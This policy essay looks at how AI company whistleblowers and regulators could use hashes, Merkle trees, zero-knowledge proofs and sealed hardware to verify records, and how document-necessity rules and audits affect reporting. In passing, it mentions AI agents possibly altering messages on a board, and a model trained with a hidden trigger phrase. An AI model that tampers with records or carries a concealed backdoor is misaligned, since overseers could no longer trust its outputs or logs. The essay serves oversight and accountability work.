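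The regulator may eventually need to identify the users to find out whether any of them stopped taking their medication and to warn those still at risk. If it can demand the company's records, it can look up the users by their reference numbers, so the evaluator does not have to include their names.

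## Can cryptographic proofs replace the documents?

Cryptography can sometimes let one person prove a fact about a file to another without handing over the file. An employee who could do this would not have to send trade secrets, hazardous details or users' conversations. An AI regulator might want proof of three quite different claims:

- a record is genuine and nobody has altered it
- a particular model produced a particular result
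- the developer trained the model in the way it says it did.

An employee can sometimes support the first claim with an ordinary computer. Proving the other two usually takes the model weights, expensive hardware and the developer's cooperation.

### Fixing the contents of a file

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short value, the file's hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, always gives 32 bytes. Changing a single comma in the file gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash.

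A hash can therefore serve as a cryptographic commitment, a short value that fixes the content of a file without revealing it. Suppose that in March the fictional evaluator hashes the results file for the failed test and sends the regulator only the hash. In June the regulator gets the file from the company and hashes it. If the two hashes match, the company has handed over exactly the file she saw.

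A plain hash can give away the content if someone can guess it. Suppose the file contained only the line "Run 4417: 37 of 50 attempts failed". Anyone who knew the format and the run number could hash all 51 possible versions, from 0 failures to 50, and see which one matched. The evaluator can prevent this with a salt, a long random number:

1. She generates a random salt of 32 bytes.
2. She joins the salt to the contents of the file, hashes the two together and gives the regulator only the result.
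3. She keeps the salt and notes the file's name and version.
4. Once the regulator has the company's copy, she reveals the salt. The regulator joins it to that copy, computes the hash and compares.

An outsider would now have to guess the salt as well, and there are 2²⁵⁶ possibilities.

The evaluator can record a file's hash without taking a copy of the file, which could spare her a dispute about how she acquired it. But nobody can recover a file from its 32-byte hash, so the hash is useless to the regulator if the company deletes the original. If the company supplies a file that doesn't match the hash, the mismatch is hard to interpret. The company may have altered the file or exported it in a new format, or the evaluator may have hashed something she made up. A match is much stronger evidence, because the company supplied the file.

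### One entry in a log of a million

A Merkle tree combines many hashes into one. Suppose a developer keeps a log of 1,048,576 test runs. The developer hashes each entry with its own salt, then joins the hashes in pairs and hashes each pair, which leaves 524,288 hashes. It repeats the pairing until one hash remains, called the root. This takes 20 rounds in all, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. The developer then sends the root to the regulator.

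To prove that an entry belongs to the log, an employee needs the entry, its salt, its position and 20 other hashes, one from each round. The regulator hashes the entry with its salt, joins the result to the first of the 20 hashes, hashes the pair, and repeats this with each remaining hash. If the final result equals the root, the entry was in the log when the developer sent the root. The 20 hashes take up 20 × 32 = 640 bytes, while the hashes of all the entries would take up about 34 million bytes. Doubling the length of the log would add only 32 bytes to the proof.

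With such a proof, the evaluator could show, without sending any other entry, that her company had recorded the failed test. The proof works only if the developer gave the root to an outsider before the dispute began. If the evaluator built a tree from her own copies of the files, its root would prove only what was in those copies. *Lightweight Selective Disclosure for Verifiable Documents on Blockchain* (Saito and Watanabe, 2021) suggests storing the root on a blockchain, a shared public record that is very hard to rewrite, so that anyone can confirm that the documents existed when the root was stored.

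Regularly sending roots to an outsider would also help investigators. After the Hugging Face attack, METR could not rule out that AI agents had altered the messages on their own message board. If OpenAI had sent an outsider a root of the board every hour, METR could have detected any change to a message after the first root that covered it.

A Merkle proof cannot show that a log is complete, because the developer could have left out a failed test before computing the root. Numbering the runs and sending roots often would make an omission harder to hide, but someone could still run a test outside the logging system.

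### Signed records with parts removed

A digital signature shows who issued a record. The issuer signs with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An ordinary signature covers the whole document, so blacking out one name makes the signature invalid.

An issuer can avoid this by salting and hashing each part of the record separately and signing the hashes. The holder can then reveal some parts with their salts and leave only the hashes of the rest. Saito and Watanabe designed a document format that works this way, for people who want to show a shop their date of birth and nothing else. If the evaluator's company signed its test records like this, she could reveal the run number, date and score and hide the prompts and answers. The regulator could check the signature and would see that she had removed something.

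Some methods use zero-knowledge proofs to work on records whose issuer never planned for redaction. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement about hidden data is true without revealing anything else about the data. *zk-X509* (2026) describes a system that lets the holder of an existing identity certificate prove her country or employer while hiding her name. *zkTax* (2023) applies a similar idea to tax records, so that a politician, for example, could prove a fact about a tax return without publishing it.

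In zk-X509, the person checking the proof cannot tell a hidden field from an empty one. This is good for privacy, but a regulator may need to know that a passage is missing.

The same approach could work on email. Many companies' mail servers sign outgoing messages under a standard called DKIM, so an employee who has the original message may already hold a signed company record. The signature normally covers the whole text, so she cannot cut out a paragraph without invalidating it. But she could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that a signed message from the company's domain contained a certain sentence, without revealing the rest. The company would not have to cooperate, because its server has already signed the message.

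This method has several weaknesses. A message between two colleagues may never pass through the server that signs emails. The signature shows that the company's system sent the message, not that its content is true. One sentence can also mislead without the rest of the email. If the regulator is allowed to see the whole email, it is simpler to send the original with its signature intact.

### Proving that a model gave an answer

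Suppose the company admits the test took place but says a different model produced the dangerous answers. A zero-knowledge proof could settle this if the company had committed to its model's weights beforehand. In *NanoZK* (Wang, 2026), the prover has the weights, the input and every intermediate value in the calculation. The verifier has a Merkle root of the weights, the answer and a separate proof for each layer of the model. The verifier accepts the answer only if every proof passes and each layer's output matches the next layer's input.

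To make such a proof, the prover first rewrites the model's calculation as equations over whole numbers. Much of the calculation is very long sums. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) explains sumcheck, a method for checking a claimed sum of 2ⁿ terms in *n* short rounds, so a sum of about a million terms takes 20 rounds. In each round, the prover sends a short formula and the verifier replies with a random number. A prover who lied about the total has to send a false formula. Two different formulas of degree *d* can give the same result for at most *d* inputs, so a random input chosen from a huge number of possibilities almost always exposes the lie. For functions that are awkward to write as equations, the prover shows that each input appears with its output in an agreed table.

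The table shows how much faster these proofs have become. The systems ran different models on different hardware, so the times are only roughly comparable.

| System | Model | What the proof covers | Time to prove | Size of proof | Time to check | Are the weights hidden? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | Llama-2-7B | One run of the model | 388 seconds | 183 kB | 2.4 seconds | Yes |
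| Sable (2026) | Qwen2.5-32B | 4,096 tokens | 92.5 seconds | 134.8 MiB | 19 seconds | No |
| FlashProve (2026) | A version of Llama 4 with 400.7 billion parameters | One token after a prompt of 1,024 | 58.8 seconds | About 18.8 MB | About 21 seconds | Yes |

*Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) gives the figures for zkLLM. *Maverick* (2026), a paper on a competing method, gives the times for FlashProve, which Anthropic built. In *Sable*, Solberg (2026) gives the size of FlashProve's proofs and the results for his own system.

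A Sable proof takes 41 to 50 times as long as running the model and costs about 6.4 cents for 4,096 tokens at public prices for graphics processors, which is cheap enough for an inspection. But each proof reveals a little about the weights, and Solberg estimates that about 19,000 proofs would reveal them completely. He therefore recommends the system only for models whose weights are already public.

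FlashProve hides the weights but by default proves only the model's most likely next token. According to Solberg, it also accepts a shortened reply as valid. If the dangerous part of an answer came at the end, a company could prove just the harmless beginning and leave out the rest.

Both systems prove the answers of a simplified version of the model that uses only whole numbers. Sable's version of Qwen2.5-32B gave the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. A company that wants to prove its answers therefore has to run the simplified version from the start. If the ordinary model failed the evaluator's test, a proof made afterwards would cover a slightly different model, which might not fail in the same way.

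Other results are less certain. *FlashProve-Next* (Song, 2026) aims to prove answers from commercial services without changing how they run their models, but its main measured proof was for a model with only 0.6 billion parameters and took 450 seconds. *Seal, Then Sample* (2026) reports a single run on a 70-billion-parameter model, which proved only a sample of the layers. Xia and colleagues list a system that handled 53 tokens a second with a 31-billion-parameter model, but their source is the vendor's own blog post.

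A regulator that can accept less than complete certainty can use methods that need less computation. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* describes a method that commits to all the intermediate values in 5.8 milliseconds, then reveals a few of them for spot checks, along with some of the weights. *TOPLOC* describes a fingerprint of a model's run that takes 258 bytes for every 32 tokens. Checking the fingerprint requires the model, so officials could do it if they can already run the model at the company.

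### Proving a test score

A regulator will usually care more about a model's score across many questions than about one answer. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (South, Camuto and colleagues, 2024) proposed combining proofs of a model's answers to a set of questions into a certificate of its overall result. A developer that knew the questions in advance could still have trained the model to pass.

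*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) deals with this by changing the order of events. The auditor decides how to calculate the score, the developer commits to the weights, and the auditor chooses the questions only after that. The developer must then prove the score of the committed model. For models of 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, the proof took 41 to 59 seconds and was about 17 to 20 MiB. For 13 billion parameters, it took 131 seconds. The auditor could check the proof in less than half a second.

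These times are limited evidence because Liang and colleagues measured the separate operations on synthetic data and added up the results, rather than timing a complete audit of a real model. The method also needs a score that a formula can calculate, such as how likely the model is to produce a refusal. It is therefore poorly suited to the long biology answers that the evaluator's colleagues graded by hand. The developer also sees the questions, so the auditor cannot safely use them again.

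Secure hardware can keep the test questions secret. A trusted execution environment is a sealed part of a computer that even its owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a procedure in which the developer loads its encrypted model and the auditor loads the encrypted test. The hardware runs the test and signs a statement of the result and the hashes of the model, the test and the software. A public log stores this statement, so the developer cannot later attach the score to another model.

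Schnabl and colleagues tried this with a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. The model produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary graphics processor. They put the cost at 21.7 times that of a graphics processor, but the prices in their results ($5.80 and $0.12 per 100,000 tokens) work out to about 48 times. The lower figure matches the cost of running the model on a standard processor without the sealed environment. They expect newer graphics processors with built-in security to cut the extra cost to as little as five times.

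Everyone involved has to trust the hardware's maker, in this case Amazon. Researchers have repeatedly broken secure hardware environments of this kind. Running the test on hardware from several makers would make a false result less likely, but it would give an attacker more chances to steal the model, because breaking any one of the environments would be enough to take it.

### Proving how the developer trained a model

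Training is much harder to prove than a single answer because it takes a long time, often involves randomness and requires far more computation, according to the survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026). Xia and colleagues report that proving one step of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) took 122 to 249 seconds for models of 3 to 13 billion parameters, about a thousand times as long as the step itself. At that rate, a run of 10,000 steps would take two to four weeks to prove. This kind of fine-tuning changes only a small set of added weights. Proving the full training of a leading model is far out of reach at these speeds.

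If such proofs became affordable, they could help with some serious allegations, such as a claim that a company trained its model to respond dangerously to a secret phrase. In ZKAudit, a system the survey describes, a developer commits to its training data and weights and proves that the weights came from training on that data. Auditors can later ask questions, such as how many documents contain the phrase, without seeing the data. But if the company had disguised the phrase, it could truthfully answer that no documents contained it.

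A training proof also assumes that the data is authentic. *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness* (2026) notes that other methods have to establish this. The proof can hide the data, but it does not hide the training procedure. *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025) points out that this procedure is often a trade secret. A company worried about its methods could therefore object to the proof as well as to the documents.

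### Why an employee can seldom make these proofs alone

To prove that her company's model gave an answer, the evaluator would need the weights and a powerful computer. Copying the weights is the most dangerous thing she could do, and running a large job on the company's own machines might expose her. Her proof would still show only that some set of weights gave the answer, and the regulator could not link those weights to the company unless the company had already committed to them. If the weights are public, the regulator can run the model without needing her proof.

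The developer can make the proof, but a developer that hid a failed test has little reason to volunteer one, so the regulator would have to order it to cooperate. A regulator with that power can often inspect the model directly, as the European Commission can, and may not need a proof. Proofs are more useful when the developer has good reason not to show its model to the people checking it, such as inspectors from a rival country.

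No proof can establish that a test was well chosen. A company could prove a perfect score on a hundred easy questions. Baker and colleagues similarly point out that inspectors under international rules may confirm a model's score without knowing whether the test addresses the danger. They treat finding undeclared computing as a separate task, because a proof about a declared model cannot reveal another that the company never mentioned. They consider whistleblower programs much closer to ready than monitoring built into or attached to chips, which they expect developers could evade until research advances substantially.

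### Who has to act, and when

| Tool | What it could show | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Salted hash of a file | The company's copy is the one the employee saw | She sends the hash before anyone changes the file |
| Signed email | The company's server sent the message | She has the original with its signature |
| Merkle tree of test runs | The company recorded a particular test | The developer gives the root to an outsider before the dispute |
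| Record signed in separate parts | The visible parts are genuine | The developer signs its records this way when it creates them |
| Proof of a model's answer | A committed model gave the answer | The developer commits to the weights and runs a version it can prove |
| Proof of a test score, or a test in sealed hardware | A committed model got a certain score | The developer cooperates with an inspection |
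| Proof of training | The weights came from the committed data and procedure | The developer commits to the data and keeps the records it needs for the proof |

Only the salted hash and the signed email could help the evaluator now. She should still send the summary and extracts (package 2), because a regulator cannot judge from a hash whether to investigate. She could add a salted hash of the full results file, which would let the regulator check the company's copy later. The company might argue that the hash made the extracts unnecessary, but that argument is weak if the company could delete the file.

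California could require developers' quarterly risk summaries under SB 53 to include the root of a Merkle tree covering every recorded test. This would add only 32 bytes to each summary, and it may be both the most useful change a legislature could make and one of the least burdensome. If the company let its testers see the proofs for their own runs, an employee could then prove that a summary had left out a recorded test by sending one entry, its salt, its position and a few hundred bytes of hashes.

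## Do necessity tests deter whistleblowers?

Few employees will be able to offer a regulator cryptographic proofs, so most have to decide for themselves which documents to send, and a necessity test makes that decision risky. Peter Menell thought an older American requirement to hand over only relevant information had discouraged people from coming forward. The same objection applies to necessity tests.

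### The argument

The argument has three steps:

1. An employee has to choose her documents before she knows what the authority already has or what it will need.
2. A court judges her choice afterwards, sometimes years later. Raphaël Halet waited more than ten years for his final answer.
3. If the court thinks she sent too much, she loses her protection.

A cautious employee may therefore send too little, or nothing at all.

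A hypothetical employee has $2 million of equity in her company, about as much as Daniel Kokotajlo risked by refusing OpenAI's exit agreement. She thinks there is a 10% chance that a court will find she disclosed too much and that she will lose all of it. Her expected loss is 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $200,000, before legal fees.

This average may understate her fear. Sayidali and colleagues point out that equity makes up much of the pay at many leading AI companies, and that employees often can't sell it until the company arranges a sale. Someone with most of her wealth in one company may care more about the 10% chance of ruin than about the average.

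A whistleblower can reduce her risk without staying silent. If leaving out the full transcripts cut her chance of losing $2 million from 10% to 2%, her expected loss would fall from $200,000 to $40,000. A necessity test might therefore shorten more reports than it prevents. That would do a great deal of harm unless the regulator could demand the transcripts itself, in which case it would do little.

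The necessity test is only one of the risks she faces. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the company will retaliate and she will lose the equity whatever she sends. Her expected loss from retaliation is $600,000. The 10% risk from the test matters only in the other 70% of cases, so it adds 0.70 × 0.10 × $2,000,000 = $140,000. Abolishing the test would therefore reduce her expected loss only from $740,000 to $600,000.

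The third step does not hold under every law. Under the EU directive, an employee who reasonably believed she needed to send a document keeps her protection, and one who sent a few unnecessary pages should lose it only for those pages. The argument is much stronger against a rule like section 26 of Australia's act, which a court could read as removing protection from the whole disclosure.

### Evidence about retaliation

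There is reasonable evidence that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, although the most striking figure is weak. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a Movchan Agency survey of AI workers. In it, 82% said they had stayed quiet in an internal meeting about a safety, capability or accuracy concern because speaking up felt professionally risky. When asked why, 42% cited fear of an industry blacklist and 40% fear of losing equity. The agency published the results on its own blog, and the 82% includes people worried only about accuracy.

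A necessity test is unlikely to explain this silence, because employees can raise a concern in a meeting without handing over documents. The finding still matters because many whistleblowers start inside the company, and those who give up at that stage never have to decide what to send a regulator. *Call on AI Companies*, an appeal for companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, cites SEC data showing that three-quarters of award recipients first tried to raise their concerns internally.

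Some AI employees do speak up. After the Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon publicly resigned in September 2026, journalists interviewed a dozen employees of leading AI companies, and six said some workers were urging top executives to pause development (The Irish Times, *‘Gambling with our lives’*, 2026). But joining colleagues in a general appeal is probably safer than sending a regulator evidence against one's employer.

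For *Protections for Whistleblowers and Others* (2026), the U.S. Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, interviewed officials at four agencies and specialists from six organizations that help whistleblowers or advise employers. Most of the specialists said that retaliation, or fear of it, discourages people from reporting. One said that some employees expect retaliation at work but consider being blacklisted across their whole field worse. Two also mentioned the cost of hiring a lawyer. These specialists know the subject well, but they were few, and GAO did not measure how often each fear stopped someone from reporting.

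Academic research also links a greater perceived threat of retaliation to a weaker intention to report. *Plausible Deniability Guarantees for Whistleblowers* (Richter and Kusner, 2026) cites studies from 1986, 2005 and 2013 that found this link. But a weaker intention may not stop someone from reporting. More than 40% of the whistleblowers whom Beri and Baker studied were worried about retaliation and reported anyway.

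### Evidence about necessity tests

None of this research measured whether people stay silent because they are afraid of sending too many documents. There is very little direct evidence that necessity tests deter whistleblowers.

The closest evidence comes from GAO's findings on confidentiality agreements. Most of its specialists said that unclear or overly restrictive agreements deter employees. Even an unenforceable agreement can deter them, because they may not know it is unenforceable. An employee who cannot tell whether her contract binds her probably also cannot tell whether a judge would consider every document she disclosed necessary.

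The comparison is imperfect because employees sign their confidentiality agreements, and employers can remind them of the terms, but few engineers are likely to have heard of Article 21 of the EU directive. A necessity test can't deter someone who doesn't know it exists. It may have more effect once an engineer consults a lawyer, who has to warn her about it.

Two whistleblower lawyers argue in Bloomberg Government's *AI Needs Whistleblowers to Expose Problems as Technology Grows* (2026) that California's SB 53 will leave people silent. They object to its high threshold for danger and its failure to explicitly authorise compensation for economic harm or emotional distress. They argue from experience and offer no data. SB 53 does not expressly limit how much a whistleblower may disclose, so if the lawyers are right, removing such limits is not enough to make employees feel safe.

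Nobody appears to publish a count of lawsuits against whistleblowers over documents. Companies sued Timothy Loftus, Michael Pircio and Joshua Callington, but these cases don't show how often such suits occur. Official figures cover retaliation cases instead. The SEC brought five actions over retaliation between the start of its whistleblower program in 2011 and November 2024. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) handles retaliation complaints under more than 20 federal laws. In fiscal 2023, it found reasonable cause to believe that employers had retaliated in 23 cases, while 868 complaints ended in settlements, which give other employees no ruling on how much they may safely take.

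Legal threats can be even harder to count, because many never reach a court. The Information, a technology news site, reports that an unnamed company sent the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) a cease-and-desist letter while AIWI was campaigning for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. AIWI had not leaked any of the company's documents.

Better evidence may come from a survey that AIWI developed with Coventry University, which was still open in June 2026. It asks staff at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft AI, OpenAI and xAI about barriers to speaking up. An experiment could test the deterrence argument more directly. Researchers could show AI workers the same story about a hidden test result, tell some of them that the law protects only necessary documents, and ask everyone whether they would report it and what they would send. The answers would be hypothetical,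 but any difference between the groups would come from the rule.

### The case for keeping a limit

Employers can argue that they would restrict access to information if staff could lawfully send an authority anything they could open. That could make AI less safe, since an evaluator cannot report a failed test she never sees. But developers already restrict access because they fear theft, and further restrictions would slow research by preventing researchers from seeing each other's results. It is hard to know how much more companies would restrict access.

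A second argument is that rivals could pass theft off as whistleblowing. LawAI gives the example of a company that hires a competitor's employee for her access to secrets. Limiting who may receive disclosures already deals with most of this problem. Courts can also refuse to protect the misuse of secrets regardless of how much material is involved, as in the health care case *Sorensen v. Polukoff*.

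The best reason for a limit is the harm that disclosure can do to other people. The schoolchildren in the records that Ivonne Saavedra allegedly took had no say in her dispute with the school board, and neither do the users whose conversations an AI company's employee might copy. A secure recipient reduces the danger to them but can't remove it. This justifies a limit on personal records and, for similar reasons, on hazardous detail. It is a much weaker reason to limit disclosure of a company's launch approvals or drafts of its risk report, because extra pages of those mainly put the employer at risk.

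### Which remedies would help?

The table applies two possible reforms to the invented example. Its assumptions are that a reasonable-belief standard would halve the chance of losing, and that an employee who lost protection only for surplus documents would owe $50,000 for them.

| Rule | Chance that she loses | What she loses | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sending too much removes all protection | 10% | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
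| The same, but reasonable belief is enough | 5% | $2,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Only the surplus loses protection | 10% | $50,000 | $5,000 |
| Both reforms | 5% | $50,000 | $2,500 |

Companies should find a reasonable-belief standard fairly easy to accept, because several already apply a similar one to the allegation itself. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) survey, four said their policies explicitly protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause to believe a violation occurred. A legislature would have to extend that standard to the choice of documents, and the employee would still have to predict what a judge would find reasonable.

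Removing protection only from the surplus material helps more in this example because it reduces what she can lose. Recital 91 of the EU directive gives some support to this approach. To work, the rule must also stop the company from firing her over a few surplus pages, or she could still lose the equity. The rule should not cover someone who adds the model weights to a report about a missing test, since the surplus would then be the most dangerous part of the disclosure.

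A fixed list of records that employees may always send would give them the most certainty, because they could check it before acting. But a company could move important information into a kind of record the list does not mention. Judges might also treat any record not on the list as forbidden, so the law should state that other records can still qualify.

Advice before disclosure can help under any of these rules, and the AI whistleblower office that Beri and Baker propose could provide it. Free advice would address the concern about legal fees. An adviser would need only a description of the files, and written advice could later help show that the employee's belief was reasonable. But an adviser who fears blame may tell her to send too little, and she may not have time to get advice if the company is about to delete the evidence.

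Lawmakers could also make the employer prove that the employee had no reasonable grounds for sending a document. Recital 97 of the EU directive already supports this in lawsuits. The employer would often find this hard to prove, since it may not know what the regulator had or needed. The rule would protect the employee when the evidence is unclear, but she may still have to pay a lawyer and wait for a ruling.

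Sayidali and colleagues object that the current American AI bills help people only after they have spoken. They want Congress to copy the SEC's ban on restrictive agreements, which applies even if nobody has reported anything. They also want the law to list clawing back equity as a form of retaliation, because a court might otherwise dismiss the value of private-company shares as speculative. These proposals address fears that employees have actually expressed, so there is a stronger case that they would increase reporting than that changes to the necessity test alone would.

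### Hiding who prompted an audit

Even a confidential report can expose an employee if an auditor arrives at her company soon afterwards and only four people knew about the problem. In July 2026, Richter and Kusner proposed making audits partly random, so that a company could not be sure a report had prompted its audit.

In this method, the auditor counts the reports about each company, or each team within a company, adds random noise to every count, and audits the target with the highest noisy count. After the audit, that target's count restarts at zero.

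The guarantee is that adding or removing one report changes the probability of any set of audit decisions by at most a number, *δ*. Richter and Kusner prove that watching the audits then adds at most *δ*/2 to a company's chance of correctly guessing whether someone filed that report. If *δ* is 0.1 and the company starts with even odds, its chance of guessing correctly is at most 55%. The limit rises to 65% if the same employee files three reports.

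A simpler method is to follow the reports sometimes and otherwise choose a target at random. Richter and Kusner show that this barely improves on always choosing at random. With ten targets and *δ* = 0.1, the auditor would miss the most-reported target at least 80% of the time, compared with 90% for a random choice. Noisy counts work better when there are many reports, because a large lead can outweigh the noise.

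Under Richter and Kusner's method, a single report does little to help an auditor choose which company to audit first. Suppose the auditor plans 12 audits with *δ* = 0.1, and has one report about the first of two companies and none about the second. The formula implies that the first audit would go to the wrong company about 45% of the time, compared with about 10% if there were ten reports. This is a serious drawback for AI, where a regulator might receive only one tip about a hidden test. The method also counts reports without considering how serious they are, so a regulator that learned of an imminent danger would probably have to set the method aside and investigate at once.

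The proposal addresses the fear of being identified from an audit, not the fear of disclosing too much. If the company learned the employee's name another way, a court would still apply the necessity test to her documents. Richter and Kusner assume a trustworthy auditor, and they tested the method only in simulations. They also warn that it does not protect against leaks from access logs. If the evaluator opened forty transcripts the night before she reported, the company could identify her from the log, however randomly the auditor chose. She would leave fewer traces by sending a run number she already knew.
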